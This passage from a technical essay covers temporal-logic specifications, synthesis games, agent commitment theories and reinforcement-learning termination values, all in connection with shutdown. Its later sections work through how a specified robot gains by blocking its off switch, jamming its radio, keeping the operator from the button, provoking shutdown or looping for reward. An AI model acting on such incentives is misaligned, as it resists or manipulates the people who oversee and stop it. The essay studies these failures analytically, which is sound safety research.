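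Letting the overseer decide when the history ends causes no trouble for G not-spill. Every prefix of the history satisfies the formula exactly when the robot never spills, which is what most people would expect the formula to mean. If the robot decides, it can satisfy the formula by stopping at the first moment, before it has carried anything.

A robot that chooses when the history ends can also easily satisfy "Every request is eventually answered", or G(request → F report). It can report once and stop at that moment, because the report answers every request so far. If an overseer chooses the end instead, the robot must answer each request at the moment it arrives, because the history could end there. If the robot needs even one step to react, the overseer can make it fail by making a request and then pressing the switch.

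Some objectives are achievable for an agent that runs forever but not for one that must choose a time to stop. Suppose each report must come strictly after the request it answers, as in G(request → X F report), and people make a new request at every moment. A robot that runs forever can satisfy this formula by reporting at every moment, but a robot that must eventually stop cannot, because the request made at its last moment goes unanswered.

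If one prefix fails, nothing that happens later can change that, so "every prefix satisfies φ" is always a safety property. Conversely, LTLf formulas on all prefixes can express every safety property that LTL can, a result that Zhu and De Giacomo (2022), in *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights*, take from earlier work. So if others may stop an agent at any moment, we can hold it to safety properties and nothing stronger. A designer can still require a delivery by a deadline, using the weak next:

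$$\textit{delivered} \text{ or } \text{N}(\textit{delivered} \text{ or } \text{N}\,\textit{delivered})$$

Every prefix satisfies this exactly when the robot delivers within the first three moments or somebody stops it before the third. (If chance ends the history, the robot can often only make success probable, and the problem is then close to discounting.)

### Synthesis as a game

*Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2015) shows how to compute a strategy for an agent that chooses when the history ends. The input is an LTLf formula and a division of its propositions into those the agent controls, such as *report*, and those the environment controls, such as *request*. A strategy sets the agent's propositions at each moment, based on what the environment has done so far. It wins if it leads to a history that satisfies the formula, whatever the environment does.

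The algorithm translates the formula into a nondeterministic finite automaton and then into a deterministic one. Each translation can increase the size exponentially. The deterministic automaton then defines a game. In each round, both players set their propositions, and the automaton moves to its next state. The agent wins when the automaton reaches an accepting state, where the game can end.

The algorithm finds the states from which the agent can win by working backwards from the set $Acc$ of accepting states. It starts with $W_0 = Acc$. In each round, $W_{i+1}$ contains $W_i$ and every state from which the agent has a move that leads into $W_i$ whatever the environment does. So $W_i$ contains the states from which the agent can win in at most $i$ steps. When a round adds no states, the resulting set is the *winning region*. The agent has a winning strategy exactly when the initial state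 is in this region.

For example, suppose the robot is in the lobby and can take a ramp or a lift to the recipient. Nobody can block the ramp, but people outside can hold the lift for as long as they like. $W_0$ contains only the state in which the robot has delivered. $W_1$ adds the ramp, and $W_2$ adds the lobby, because the robot can choose the ramp from there. The lift never enters the winning region, because a robot in the lift may still deliver but can't guarantee that it will. Under the winning strategy, the robot always moves to a state that the algorithm added in an earlier round, so here it goes from the lobby to the ramp and then to the recipient.

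Camacho, Bienvenu and McIlraith (2018), in *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures*, conclude that if an agent can guarantee an LTLf objective at all, it can do so within a fixed number of steps, which is at most the number of states in the automaton. The formula F delivered sets no deadline, but a robot that can guarantee it can also meet some deadline, although that deadline may be very late. The synthesis problem is complete for doubly exponential time, so the time taken by the two translations is unavoidable in the worst case.

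De Giacomo and Vardi's strategies don't include a signal for the end, and several prefixes of one run may satisfy the formula. Camacho and colleagues add an output *end*, which the agent must give exactly once. Zhu and De Giacomo use a *stop* action that the agent must eventually take and then repeat forever, and the history ends just before the first *stop*. In *Multi-Property Synthesis* (2026), the agent chooses a *done* action in an accepting state. Camacho and colleagues note that adding the signal doesn't change which objectives the agent can guarantee. But the signal does show which history the agent has chosen. A robot that passes through its bay and drives on has a prefix that satisfies FG parked in LTLf, but that prefix is its whole history only if the robot stops in the bay.

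When an overseer may end the run at any moment, we need a different computation, which starts with all accepting states and repeatedly removes those from which no move is sure to keep the robot in the set. The robot can guarantee the objective if its starting state is never removed. For F delivered, the lobby is not accepting, so the robot has lost before it moves. Aminof and colleagues use the same kind of game to find strategies for the environment. They also show that the environment can guarantee "not φ" exactly when the agent cannot guarantee φ.

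### Escaping an objective by stopping early

An agent that controls when the history ends can also escape an objective that rests on assumptions about others. Camacho and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner that must clean a living room and a bedroom, but must never vacuum a room while the cat is in it. The cat is always in one of the two rooms and might stay in a dirty one forever, so the designer assumes that it eventually leaves each room. The specification then requires the robot to do its job only if these assumptions hold.

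The robot can satisfy this implication by ending the run on its first move. The history then has only one moment, so the cat never leaves the room it is in. This makes the assumption false and the implication true.

Camacho and colleagues fix this by evaluating the assumption on the endless history, which continues after the robot stops, and the objective only on the part up to the *end* signal. The robot must end every run on which the assumption holds, and it must have met the objective whenever it ends a run. It therefore has to vacuum the room without the cat, wait for the cat to move, and vacuum the other room. There is no longer a fixed deadline, because the cat can take any amount of time to move.

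Aminof and colleagues would reject this assumption. They allow an assumption only if the environment can guarantee it whatever the agent does. For finite histories, this means the environment must be able to guarantee it wherever the agent stops. "The cat eventually leaves each room" fails this test because the agent may stop before the cat leaves. Similarly, an agent under an overseer can't guarantee F delivered because the overseer may end the history before delivery.

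### Building endless objectives from finite ones

A robot meant to run for years has no planned last moment, but we may still care when it could acceptably stop. The four prefix quantifiers of LTLf+ are useful here. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* matches them to classes in a hierarchy of temporal properties that Manna and Pnueli described in detail in 1990, as shown in the first two columns of the table. The third column is an interpretation, since the paper does not link the quantifiers to who stops the run.

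| Prefixes that must satisfy φ | Class | Who could choose the end |
|---|---|---|
| some prefix | guarantee: something good happens | the agent |
| all prefixes | safety: nothing bad ever happens | an overseer, at any moment |
| infinitely many | recurrence: something good happens infinitely often | an overseer gives notice, and the agent then picks the moment |
| all but finitely many | persistence: from some point on, nothing bad happens | an overseer, at any moment after a settling-in period |

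The third row holds because, when infinitely many prefixes satisfy φ, there is always another one to come, however late the overseer gives notice. The agent can continue until it reaches one and then stop.

The fourth row needs a qualification, because the agent may not know when the settling-in period is over. Suppose the robot stays in its bay except during a fire drill, which happens at most once. It can guarantee that it is parked at all but finitely many moments. But until the drill has happened, it can't guarantee that it will be parked whenever the overseer stops it.

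On an endless run, infinitely many prefixes satisfy G(request → F report) exactly when every request eventually gets a report. If requests keep coming, reports must keep coming too, and each report ends a prefix with no request pending. If requests stop, every prefix that includes the answer to the last one satisfies the formula. The ordinary LTL version of this objective therefore suits a robot that is warned before it stops and may finish its answers first, but it's too weak for one whose power could fail without warning.

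The choice of quantifier matters less for the other two objectives. After a delivery, every longer prefix satisfies F delivered, so only "all prefixes" gives a different result from the other quantifiers. After a spill, every longer prefix violates G not-spill, so only "some prefix" gives a different result.

A designer can also combine quantifiers. The specification "All prefixes satisfy G not-spill, and some prefix satisfies F delivered" prohibits spills at any time but lets the robot decide when to deliver. If an overseer stops the robot before it delivers, the first part still holds on the history so far, but the second has not yet been met.

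With such combinations, LTLf+ can express exactly the properties that LTL can. Its advantage is that synthesis can still start from automata for finite histories, which avoids making Büchi automata deterministic. The algorithm builds a deterministic automaton for each LTLf formula and adjusts it to the quantifier. It makes accepting states permanent for "some prefix", since one good prefix is enough, and rejecting states permanent for "all prefixes". It then runs the automata side by side and solves a game whose winning condition depends on which marked states are visited infinitely often.

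Synthesis for LTLf+ is complete for doubly exponential time, as it is for LTLf. But deciding whether an LTLf+ formula is satisfiable, or whether a model satisfies it, is EXPSPACE-complete, so it can require exponential memory. The same problems are only PSPACE-complete for LTL. *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis* (Hausmann, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents the first working solvers. The faster method uses the four classes to split the game into simpler ones, which often helps but not always.

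### Strategies that end and strategies that run on

A tool that computes a strategy usually outputs a *transducer*, a finite-state machine that reads the environment's moves and produces the agent's. A terminating transducer has final states in which the run ends. A non-terminating one runs forever and satisfies an LTLf formula if every run has a prefix that satisfies the formula. Bansal, Li and colleagues (2023) report in *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* that most tools produce non-terminating transducers. The same algorithms compute both kinds, with the same worst-case complexity.

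Bansal and colleagues prove that checking whether a finished strategy is correct is PSPACE-complete for terminating transducers and EXPSPACE-complete for non-terminating ones. A terminating transducer is wrong if it has a finished run that violates φ, so a checker can look for such a run with an automaton for "not φ". A non-terminating transducer is wrong only if it has an infinite run on which *every* prefix violates φ. An automaton that recognises such runs, even a nondeterministic one, can need a number of states doubly exponential in the length of φ. Bansal and colleagues therefore recommend that tools produce terminating transducers.

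This extra difficulty comes from looking for one good prefix without knowing where it ends. Checking is easier when an overseer may stop the run at any moment, because a single finite run that violates φ shows that the strategy is wrong.

A robot following a non-terminating strategy can satisfy "F delivered and G not-spill" by delivering its first parcel safely and then spilling everything else it carries, because the prefix up to the first delivery already satisfies the formula. According to Bansal and colleagues, such a system never determines whether a prefix has satisfied the formula, so it can't end the game there. A designer who wants the ban on spills to last needs the combined LTLf+ objective above.

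### New goals before the end

People may also give the robot a new goal while it is still working on an old one. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. The robot has already produced a history $h$ when the new goal arrives, and it needs a strategy that satisfies the original goal from the beginning of $h$ and the new goal from the current moment. If the original goal was to visit floors A and B, and the robot has already visited A, it shouldn't have to go back there.

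Their algorithm keeps the automaton for the old goal in the state it reached after reading $h$. It builds a second automaton for the new goal, combines the two, and solves the resulting game. The worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the size of the goals, as in ordinary synthesis, but only polynomial in the length of $h$.

An alternative is formula progression, which rewrites the old goal into what remains of it. The rewritten formula can be exponentially longer, but its smallest automaton is never larger than the original automaton. In experiments, reusing the stored automata was much faster than rebuilding them from the rewritten formulas. On a benchmark about keeping one plant alive, reuse added all 30 goals within an hour, while rebuilding added 19. Neither method could add any goals on the largest counter benchmarks.

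The algorithm detects when the agent cannot guarantee the old and new goals together, but it doesn't determine which one to drop. The paper's definition of the problem also doesn't match its algorithm. The definition allows each goal to hold on a different prefix, while the combined automaton requires a single prefix on which both hold. De Giacomo and colleagues treat these requirements as equivalent, and they are for goals like F delivered, which stay satisfied once they are satisfied. But suppose the old goal is to end in the bay and the new one is to end in the corridor. A robot that drives back and forth satisfies the definition, but the algorithm correctly finds that no single stopping point satisfies both goals.

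An agent may also need to keep open options that it isn't obliged to use. Zhu and De Giacomo distinguish *duties*, which the agent must fulfil before it stops, from *rights*, which it must be able to fulfil if it chooses. In their example, a robot has a duty to clean a series of rooms and a right to recharge its battery. Its strategy keeps it in states from which it can still do both, so it can decide to recharge along the way. They also allow people to add duties and rights during execution.

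New goals can postpone the end indefinitely. Each time one arrives, the robot computes a strategy that guarantees all its goals by some deadline, but the definition of incremental synthesis doesn't require it to finish the old ones first. If people keep sending new errands, the robot can put each one ahead of the original parcel and never deliver it, even though it always has a strategy that guarantees delivery.

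## Agent goals and the clause that covers shutdown

Around 1990, researchers who describe agents by their beliefs, goals and intentions wrote rules for how long an agent must keep a goal and when the agent may drop it. The rules apply, for example, to a delivery that new errands keep postponing. They don't mention shutdown, so a designer has to either work out what they imply for an agent that stops with a goal unfinished or write a clause about shutdown into the goal.

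### Persistent goals and escape conditions

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, analyse commitment through the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, give a version with an escape condition. In it, the robot has a *persistent goal* to deliver, relative to a reason $q$, if

- it believes that it has not delivered yet;
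- it wants F delivered;
- it goes on wanting F delivered until it believes that it has delivered, believes that delivery will never happen, or believes that $q$ is false.

The "until" is weak, so the agent may never form any of these beliefs. The reason, $q$, usually links a subgoal to a larger goal. For example, the robot wants to reach the lift only as long as it wants to deliver the parcel. "Never spill" cannot be a persistent goal for a robot that believes it will never spill, because the first condition requires the agent to believe that its goal is not yet true.

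*Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, 2005) explains that in this logic each possible world is a course of events that runs through all the integers, so no history ends, and that agents have consistent beliefs and goals at every moment. A robot that has been shut down permanently therefore still has beliefs and goals, and the modeller has to choose them. If they stay as they were at the moment of shutdown, the robot never stops wanting F delivered, which contradicts Cohen and Levesque's assumption that agents eventually drop every such goal. If the shutdown instead wipes the goal without producing one of the three releasing beliefs, the third condition was already false before the shutdown, because it concerns the future. The robot therefore never had a persistent goal to deliver F, however hard it was trying.

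A shutdown fits the definition more easily if the robot learns of it in advance. If the robot believes that it will soon be off for good and that nobody else will deliver the parcel, it must drop the goal, because in this logic an agent can't want what it believes impossible. A designer can also use the escape condition, with "nobody has ordered a shutdown" as $q$. Levesque and colleagues suggest something similar for teams, whose members could use the condition to end a commitment on a set date. But the escape condition only permits the robot to drop the goal, so a robot that hears the order and continues to the recipient's desk does not violate the definition.

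Shutdown creates an additional problem for teams. If two robots are jointly committed to a delivery and one privately discovers that it is impossible, that robot acquires a new goal of making this known to both, so its partner can rely on being told. Levesque and colleagues assume for simplicity that the robots can always reach this shared belief. A sudden power cut breaks the assumption because a robot without power cannot report that it has stopped, so its partner remains committed.

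The assumption that agents eventually drop their goals also makes it possible to prove that a goal will be achieved without assuming that the agent does anything. Suppose a robot has a persistent goal to deliver a parcel, its beliefs about delivery are always correct, and it won't come to believe that delivery is impossible before it drops the goal. It must drop the goal at some point, and the only belief left that would allow this is that it has delivered the parcel. That belief is correct, so the parcel arrives. Creel reports Munindar Singh's objection that, by the same reasoning, Helmut Kohl, then Germany's chancellor, would reach the top of Mount Everest because Singh had a persistent goal that he should. Creel replaces the assumption with more limited ones. The objection is serious for an agent with an off switch, because the theory reaches its conclusion by excluding the runs in which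 somebody switches the agent off halfway.

### Intentions over branching time

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention), treat intentions as basic instead of defining them through beliefs and goals. They follow the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that intentions have their own role in practical reasoning. Each possible world in their logic is a branching tree of moments, like Prior's, and their operators "inevitable" and "optional" are the quantifiers A and E. One of their sample statements is that the world will inevitably end. In the logic, this is a proposition that becomes true at some moment on every path, and because all paths are infinite, time continues afterwards.

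An agent believes what is true in all the trees it considers possible, and it intends what is true in all the trees it has committed itself to. Each tree it considers possible must have a goal tree, made by cutting branches away, and each goal tree must have an intention tree made in the same way. In the earlier model, with a loop added at $s_{off}$, the robot either delivers or goes to $s_{off}$. It can believe that both branches are possible and still intend AF delivered, because its intention tree can leave out the shutdown branch. Yet the operator decides whether that branch occurs. Rao and Georgeff allow this, saying that the agent's goals may depend on events that other agents carry out.

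They then define three strategies of commitment.

| Strategy | The robot keeps intending AF delivered until |
|---|---|
| Blind | it believes it has delivered |
| Single-minded | it believes it has delivered, or it no longer believes EF delivered |
| Open-minded | it believes it has delivered, or EF delivered is no longer one of its goals |

"Until" is weak here as well, so a blindly committed robot could keep its intention forever. The "no infinite deferral" axiom rules this out by requiring agents to give up every intention eventually. Together the two axioms imply that on every path the robot eventually believes it has delivered. If somebody switches the robot off for good before then and it never forms this belief, the path violates one of the axioms. Blind commitment is therefore a poor model of any agent that other people can stop.

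Single-minded commitment handles the same path better. If the shutdown wipes the robot's beliefs, it no longer believes that it can deliver, and the intention lapses. Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, the robot could not drop the intention, because it would have to positively believe that delivery will never happen. Open-minded commitment is more permissive, since the robot may give up the errand while it still believes it could finish. An operator who wants the robot to stop when told would probably choose this strategy, although the axiom doesn't include a rule that an order to stop changes the robot's goals.

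The axiom against deferral also applies to intentions to maintain something. A robot that intends never to spill (G not-spill) must eventually drop that intention, possibly while carrying a full tray. Rao and Georgeff notice this and suggest restricting the axiom to intentions to act. The goal could also state when the duty ends.

### Goals as LTL patterns

Agent programming languages represent goals as explicit data that a program can adopt, suspend and drop. The two basic kinds are the *achieve goal*, F φ, and the *maintain goal*, G φ. *Representing and Reasoning about Goals and Policies of Agents* (Zhao, 2010) points out that an agent with a maintain goal has no final state to reach. *Goals in Agent Systems* (Van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) gives the common kinds of goal a single definition and general rules for adopting, pursuing and dropping them. *Intention Progression with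 Temporally Extended Goals* (Yao, Alechina and Logan) lets agents pursue goals that combine reaching a state with preserving a condition.

*Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming* (Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff, 2011) builds more complex goals from the two basic kinds, including "maintain φ until τ" and "achieve φ, then maintain ψ until τ". A personal assistant program could use the second to book a meeting and keep the participants available until it takes place. The system translates each pattern into basic goals. To pursue G φ, for example, it first adopts a goal to achieve φ if φ is not yet true, then a basic goal to maintain φ indefinitely. It drops an achieve goal when it believes φ, and a maintain-until goal when it believes τ.

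Dastani and colleagues prove that the translation is correct for infinite runs. If a program has nothing left to do, an "idling" rule repeats its last configuration forever, much like the repeated final state in the classic work on safety and liveness. The proof also assumes that whenever the agent has an active goal to achieve φ, it eventually comes to believe φ. The proof therefore doesn't cover a robot that stops with an active goal to deliver, because idling never makes the robot believe that it has delivered.

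For maintain-until goals, the proof assumes that τ arrives. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant must not book travel until the budget is approved, written as "not-bookTravel U budgetApproved". The paper allows that approval may be completely outside the agent's control. If approval never comes, the assistant violates this goal even if it never books a trip. If the goal used W instead of U, never booking a trip would satisfy it. The paper is inconsistent about this difference. It treats G φ as equivalent to "φ U *false*" when it explains the translation, but later notes that "φ U *false*" is false in LTL. G φ is actually equivalent to "φ W *false*".

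If τ is *off*, choosing U means that the agent has to be shut down in order to succeed.

### Four ways to mention shutdown

Suppose that the robot's off state is absorbing, so ordinary LTL applies to every history. Let *request* mean, from here on, that the operator has asked the robot to switch off. A designer could write any of these clauses:

- not-spill W off: the robot doesn't spill before it is off, if it is ever off;
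- not-spill U off: the same, and it must be off at some point;
- G(request → F off): after every request, it is eventually off;
- G(request → (off or X(off or X off))): after every request, it is off within two steps.

The table evaluates them over the world's history.

| History | W off | U off | Eventually off | Off within two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs forever, no spill, no request | true | false | true | true |
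| Off at step 5, no request, and the cup slides off its tray at step 9 | true | true | true | true |
| Request at step 3, runs forever, no spill | true | false | false | false |
| Request at step 3, off at step 90, no spill | true | true | true | false |
| Spill at step 2, request at step 3, off at step 4 | false | false | true | true |

The first clause is a safety property that the robot can satisfy while ignoring every request to switch off. The second combines the first with the liveness property F off. Under both clauses, as under the weak truncation operator, the cup sliding off the tray at step 9 does not count as a violation.

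The third clause requires the robot to switch off after a request but, like F delivered, sets no time limit. The deadline version is again a safety property, and a log showing the robot still on two steps after a request is enough to establish a violation. Both versions allow the robot to switch itself off before anyone asks. Both also hold if nobody ever makes a request, so a robot could satisfy them by helping to prevent requests.

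### What the clauses reward

Now suppose the robot chooses its policy to maximise the probability that its history satisfies the formula. The calculations below use invented numbers for illustration and are not results from the literature.

Suppose the robot spills with probability 0.1 in each step while it is on. The probability that it avoids a spill is 0.9 over one step and $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, over ten. If it runs forever, it will almost certainly spill. Under "not-spill W off", its best policy is to switch itself off before the first step, which guarantees success.

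If only the operator can press the switch, the robot gains from making the operator press it sooner. Suppose that in each step the operator first switches the robot off with probability 0.2, and the robot may spill only if it is still on. The probability $x$ of being off before any spill satisfies

$$x = 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.9 \times x$$

so $x$ is about 0.71. If the robot is annoying enough to raise the operator's 0.2 to 0.5, its chance of success rises to about 0.91.

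Under W, this incentive depends on the risk of a spill. A robot that can wait in its bay with no risk of spilling is certain to satisfy "not-spill W off" whether or not it is ever switched off, so it has no reason to prefer either outcome. Under "not-spill U off", it still has to get itself switched off, because waiting forever violates the formula.

Achieve goals have the opposite effect. Suppose that delivery takes five steps, nothing else can go wrong, and the operator switches the robot off with probability 0.2 in each step. The robot satisfies F delivered with probability $0.8^5$, or about 0.33. If it can block the switch at the start without using a step, the probability rises to 1. If blocking takes an extra step, during which the operator can still press the switch, the probability is still 0.8. The robot gains from staying on, even though nobody gave it that goal, because it cannot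 deliver while it is off.

A goal such as F(delivered or off) lets shutdown satisfy the goal, which removes the agent's reason to block the switch but also its reason to deliver. The weak truncation operator also removes the reason to deliver.

Combining the two kinds of goal keeps both incentives. Under "(not-spill W off) and F delivered", the robot resists shutdown until it has delivered and then seeks it. With both risks from above, it has a 0.72 probability of getting through each step without a shutdown or a spill, so it delivers safely with probability $0.72^5$, about 0.19. If it can block the operator's switch with no downside, this rises to $0.9^5$, about 0.59. To keep that probability after the delivery, it has to switch itself off at once, before it can spill anything.

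Requests create similar incentives. With "F delivered and G(request → F off)", the robot can finish its delivery after a request and then switch off, so a request doesn't lower its chance of satisfying the specification. With the two-step deadline, a request can lower that chance. Suppose that a request arrives with probability 0.2 at each moment from moment 1 on, and that the robot must be on at moment 5 to hand over the parcel. A request at moment 1, 2 or 3 then makes it impossible to satisfy both parts, so the robot's probability of success is $0.8^3$, or about 0.51. It can raise this to 1 by preventing requests. If *request* means that the robot has received a signal, the robot can do this by jamming its own radio. If it means that the operator has pressed a button, the robot has to keep the operator away from the button.

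### Safety by stopping, and when stopping is unsafe

Katoen's remark that doing nothing easily fulfils a safety property also applies partway through a run. Suppose a robot's goal consists only of safety conditions. If none has been violated yet, and none will be while the robot is off, the robot can guarantee that it meets the goal by stopping. Adding more prohibitions doesn't change this as long as an inactive robot would satisfy them all. Stopping is therefore an optimal policy when acting carries any risk of a violation.

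The exception is when stopping causes the violation. A robot that uses a powered arm to keep a cup level will drop it when the power goes off. A deadline can have the same effect. "Deliver within five steps" is a safety property, and a robot that switches off at step 2 with the parcel on its tray violates it.

Suppose the robot is on a ramp with a full cup, two steps from a flat floor. If it switches off on the ramp, the cup later slides off with probability 0.5. Each step of driving has a 0.1 chance of a spill, and switching off on the flat floor is safe. If the goal is G not-spill, evaluated over the world's history, switching off immediately succeeds with probability 0.5, while driving to the flat floor first succeeds with probability $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The robot therefore has a reason to delay a shutdown even though its only goal is a safety condition, and most owners would probably want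 it to. Under "not-spill W off", the robot would switch itself off on the ramp, because the formula doesn't count spills after the shutdown and switching off immediately is therefore certain to succeed.

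## What a finished history is worth

Maximising the probability that a history satisfies a formula means valuing each history at 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't. Under F delivered, a robot switched off one step short of the recipient gets the same 0 as one that never left its bay. A *utility function* can make finer distinctions because it can give each history any number.

The usual justification for utilities is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) applies to histories. Suppose an agent has preferences between gambles, where a gamble gives each history some probability. The preferences obey four axioms of rationality exactly when there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Somebody still has to choose how much utility a history should have if it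 ends early, because the theorem doesn't determine this.

Adding the same constant to the utility of every history changes no preferences, but adding it to every reward can, because longer histories contain more rewards and so include the constant more times.

### The zero after the end

Reinforcement learning usually treats the end of an episode as entry into an absorbing state with reward zero. The sum of the rewards up to the end then equals the sum over endless time, so one formula covers both tasks that end and tasks that don't. But this convention gives the time after the end a value of zero, and whether that is better or worse than continuing depends on the rewards the agent would otherwise receive.

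Suppose a designer wants the robot to hurry and gives it a reward of −1 for every step until the episode ends. A delivery takes ten steps, for a return of −10. If the robot drives down the stairs and breaks after two steps, its return is −2, so breaking has a higher return than delivering. If the designer instead gives it +1 per step for driving carefully, the robot does best by never delivering, because a delivery ends the episode and the rewards stop.

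De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026), in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*, came across this problem while trying to speed up learning. A known technique subtracts the average reward from every reward, so that the learner doesn't have to learn a large constant that all states share. If an engineer subtracts $b$ from every reward, an endless history loses

$$b + \gamma b + \gamma^2 b + \dots = \frac{b}{1-\gamma}$$

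whatever the agent does, so its preferences stay the same. A history with only $T$ rewards loses less, by $\gamma^T b/(1-\gamma)$. De Asis and colleagues make up the difference by giving the terminal state the value $-b/(1-\gamma)$ instead of zero. With $b = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, an endless history loses 100. A ten-step history loses about 9.6 through its rewards and about 90.4 through the terminal state, which also makes 100.

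The formula doesn't work without discounting because it divides by zero when $\gamma = 1$. For undiscounted episodes, De Asis and colleagues use a version that leaves the rewards unchanged and subtracts $b$ once, at the end, so every episode that ends loses the same amount regardless of its length.

### Learners that loop and learners that quit

Researchers who train robots by imitation had encountered the same error years earlier. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied methods in which the learner's rewards come from a second program, the *discriminator*, which estimates the probability $D$ that a step came from a human expert and not from the learner. Common rewards include $-\log(1-D)$, which is never negative, and $\log D$, which is never positive. With both rewards, the methods implicitly gave the time after an episode a value of zero.

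Their smallest example has three states, which could be the robot's bay, the lobby and the recipient's desk. The expert drives from the bay to the lobby and then to the desk, where the episode ends. Suppose the learner drives from the bay to the lobby, back to the bay, to the lobby again and then to the desk.

The best possible discriminator compares how often each step occurs in the two histories. The step from bay to lobby makes up half of each history, so $D$ is 1/2. The step from lobby to desk makes up half of the expert's history and a quarter of the learner's, so $D$ is 2/3. The expert never drives back to the bay, so $D$ is 0 for that step. With the reward $-\log(1-D)$ and logarithms to base 10, the rewards for the three steps are about 0.30, 0.48 and 0. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the return is about 0.77 for the expert's history and 1.06 for the learner's detour. The learner gains by looping,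 even though the reward for turning back is correctly 0.

This can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with an untrained one that always output 0.5, so that every step earned the same positive reward. They tested it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. The learner reached about a third of the expert's score without seeing any demonstrations, because it collected more reward the longer it stayed upright. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the learner has imitated the expert.

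With $\log D$, the reward at every step is negative, so the learner tends to end its episodes early. Kostrikov and colleagues corrected both biases by adding an explicit absorbing state and letting the discriminator learn its reward. If the expert's episodes end at the desk, the discriminator treats being finished as expert behaviour and rewards it accordingly. On tasks with a simulated robot arm, the learner failed completely without this correction, despite having 600 demonstrations, and learned quickly with it. *LS-IQ* (2023) instead calculates the value of the absorbing state directly, as its reward divided by $1-\gamma$. Kostrikov and colleagues had tried a similar formula and found it much less stable.

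*Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (Kobayashi, 2023) shows how large the effect can be with hand-written rewards. One of the tasks is to balance a simulated double pendulum. Kobayashi added a constant to the rewards to make them all positive or all negative, and kept the usual value of zero after an episode ends. With positive rewards, one learning algorithm scored about 5,500 on average. With negative rewards it scored about 36, because letting the pendulum fall was now the quickest way to end the negative rewards. Adding a constant leaves the best policy unchanged only if episodes never end, as De Asis and colleagues make clear, but Kobayashi omits this condition when remarking that the best policy stays the same.

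To fix this, Kobayashi deliberately underestimates the value of whatever follows the end of an episode, which raised the score with negative rewards to about 6,000. This suits a pendulum because its episodes end early only in failure. But a robot that underestimated the value of what follows shutdown would have a reason to avoid its off switch.

*Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) notes that positive learned rewards can stop a robot from ever finishing a manipulation task, and describes a method that shifts all rewards below zero. This works as long as finishing the task is the only way to end the episode. If the robot could also switch itself off, negative rewards would also encourage it to do that.

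### Forecasts that stop

In all these cases, somebody wrote or learned the rewards and overlooked the zero value given to a finished history. In the theory of ideal agents, that zero comes from the mathematics of prediction.

*AIXI* is a definition of an ideal learning agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives a *percept*, made up of an observation and a reward. AIXI considers every environment that a program could simulate and initially gives simpler ones more weight. It updates the weights as percepts arrive and picks the actions with the highest expected discounted reward. No computer could run it exactly, but people use it to prove things about very capable agents. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who acts on the game from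 outside. Nothing in the environment can rewrite AIXI's policy, so a shutdown can only stop the percepts.

Some of the programs that AIXI considers stop producing percepts at some point, and no algorithm can reliably find these programs and remove them. AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can therefore add up to less than 1. Suppose that, after some history $h$ and action $a$, it gives probability 0.6 to a clear corridor, 0.3 to a closed door and 0 to everything else. The missing 0.1 is the *semimeasure loss*:

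$$L(ha) = 1 - \sum_e \nu(e \mid ha)$$

where $\nu(e \mid ha)$ is the probability of the percept $e$.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the semimeasure loss as the probability that the agent dies. A policy chooses an action only after a history that ends in a percept, so an agent that receives no further percept can never act again, and its history is finite and complete.

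Martin and colleagues also consider modelling death as an absorbing state. They convert the semimeasure model into this one by adding a "death percept" with reward 0. Its probability at each step equals the semimeasure loss, and once it has occurred it repeats forever. The probabilities now add up to 1, and no history ends. They prove that every policy has the same value in both environments, because the death percepts add only zero-reward terms to the sum.

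An agent that uses a semimeasure therefore behaves as if death had reward 0, although its model doesn't contain that number. Two theorems follow for an agent that knows its environment. If no reward is negative and some available action has a value above 0, the agent will not take an action that is certain to kill it at once. If all rewards are negative and such an action is available, the agent will take it. With rewards between 0 and 1, the usual choice, death is the worst outcome for the agent. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, death becomes the best outcome, and some designs for shutdown-seeking agents deliberately use this.

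### The perilous environment

Both theorems concern certain death, while a robot usually faces a smaller risk. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example of such a risk, called the "perilous" environment. The agent has two actions. Action 1 is safe and earns a reward of 1. Action 2 earns 2, but each time the agent chooses it, the history ends with probability 1/2 before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$, so the weights (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on) add up to 1.

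The policy that always chooses action 1 has value 1. The policy that always chooses action 2 receives its reward at step $t$ only if it has survived $t$ times, which has probability $2^{-t}$. Its value is

$$2\left(\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{16} + \tfrac{1}{64} + \dots\right) = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

so the agent prefers the safe policy.

Subtracting 3 from every reward makes action 1 earn −2 and action 2 earn −1. The safe policy then has value −2. The risky one has value −1/3, because the bracket above adds up to 1/3. The agent now prefers the risky policy, although the gap between the two rewards has not changed. The subtraction lowers the safe policy's value by the full 3 but the risky policy's by only 1, because the risky policy's history usually ends early.

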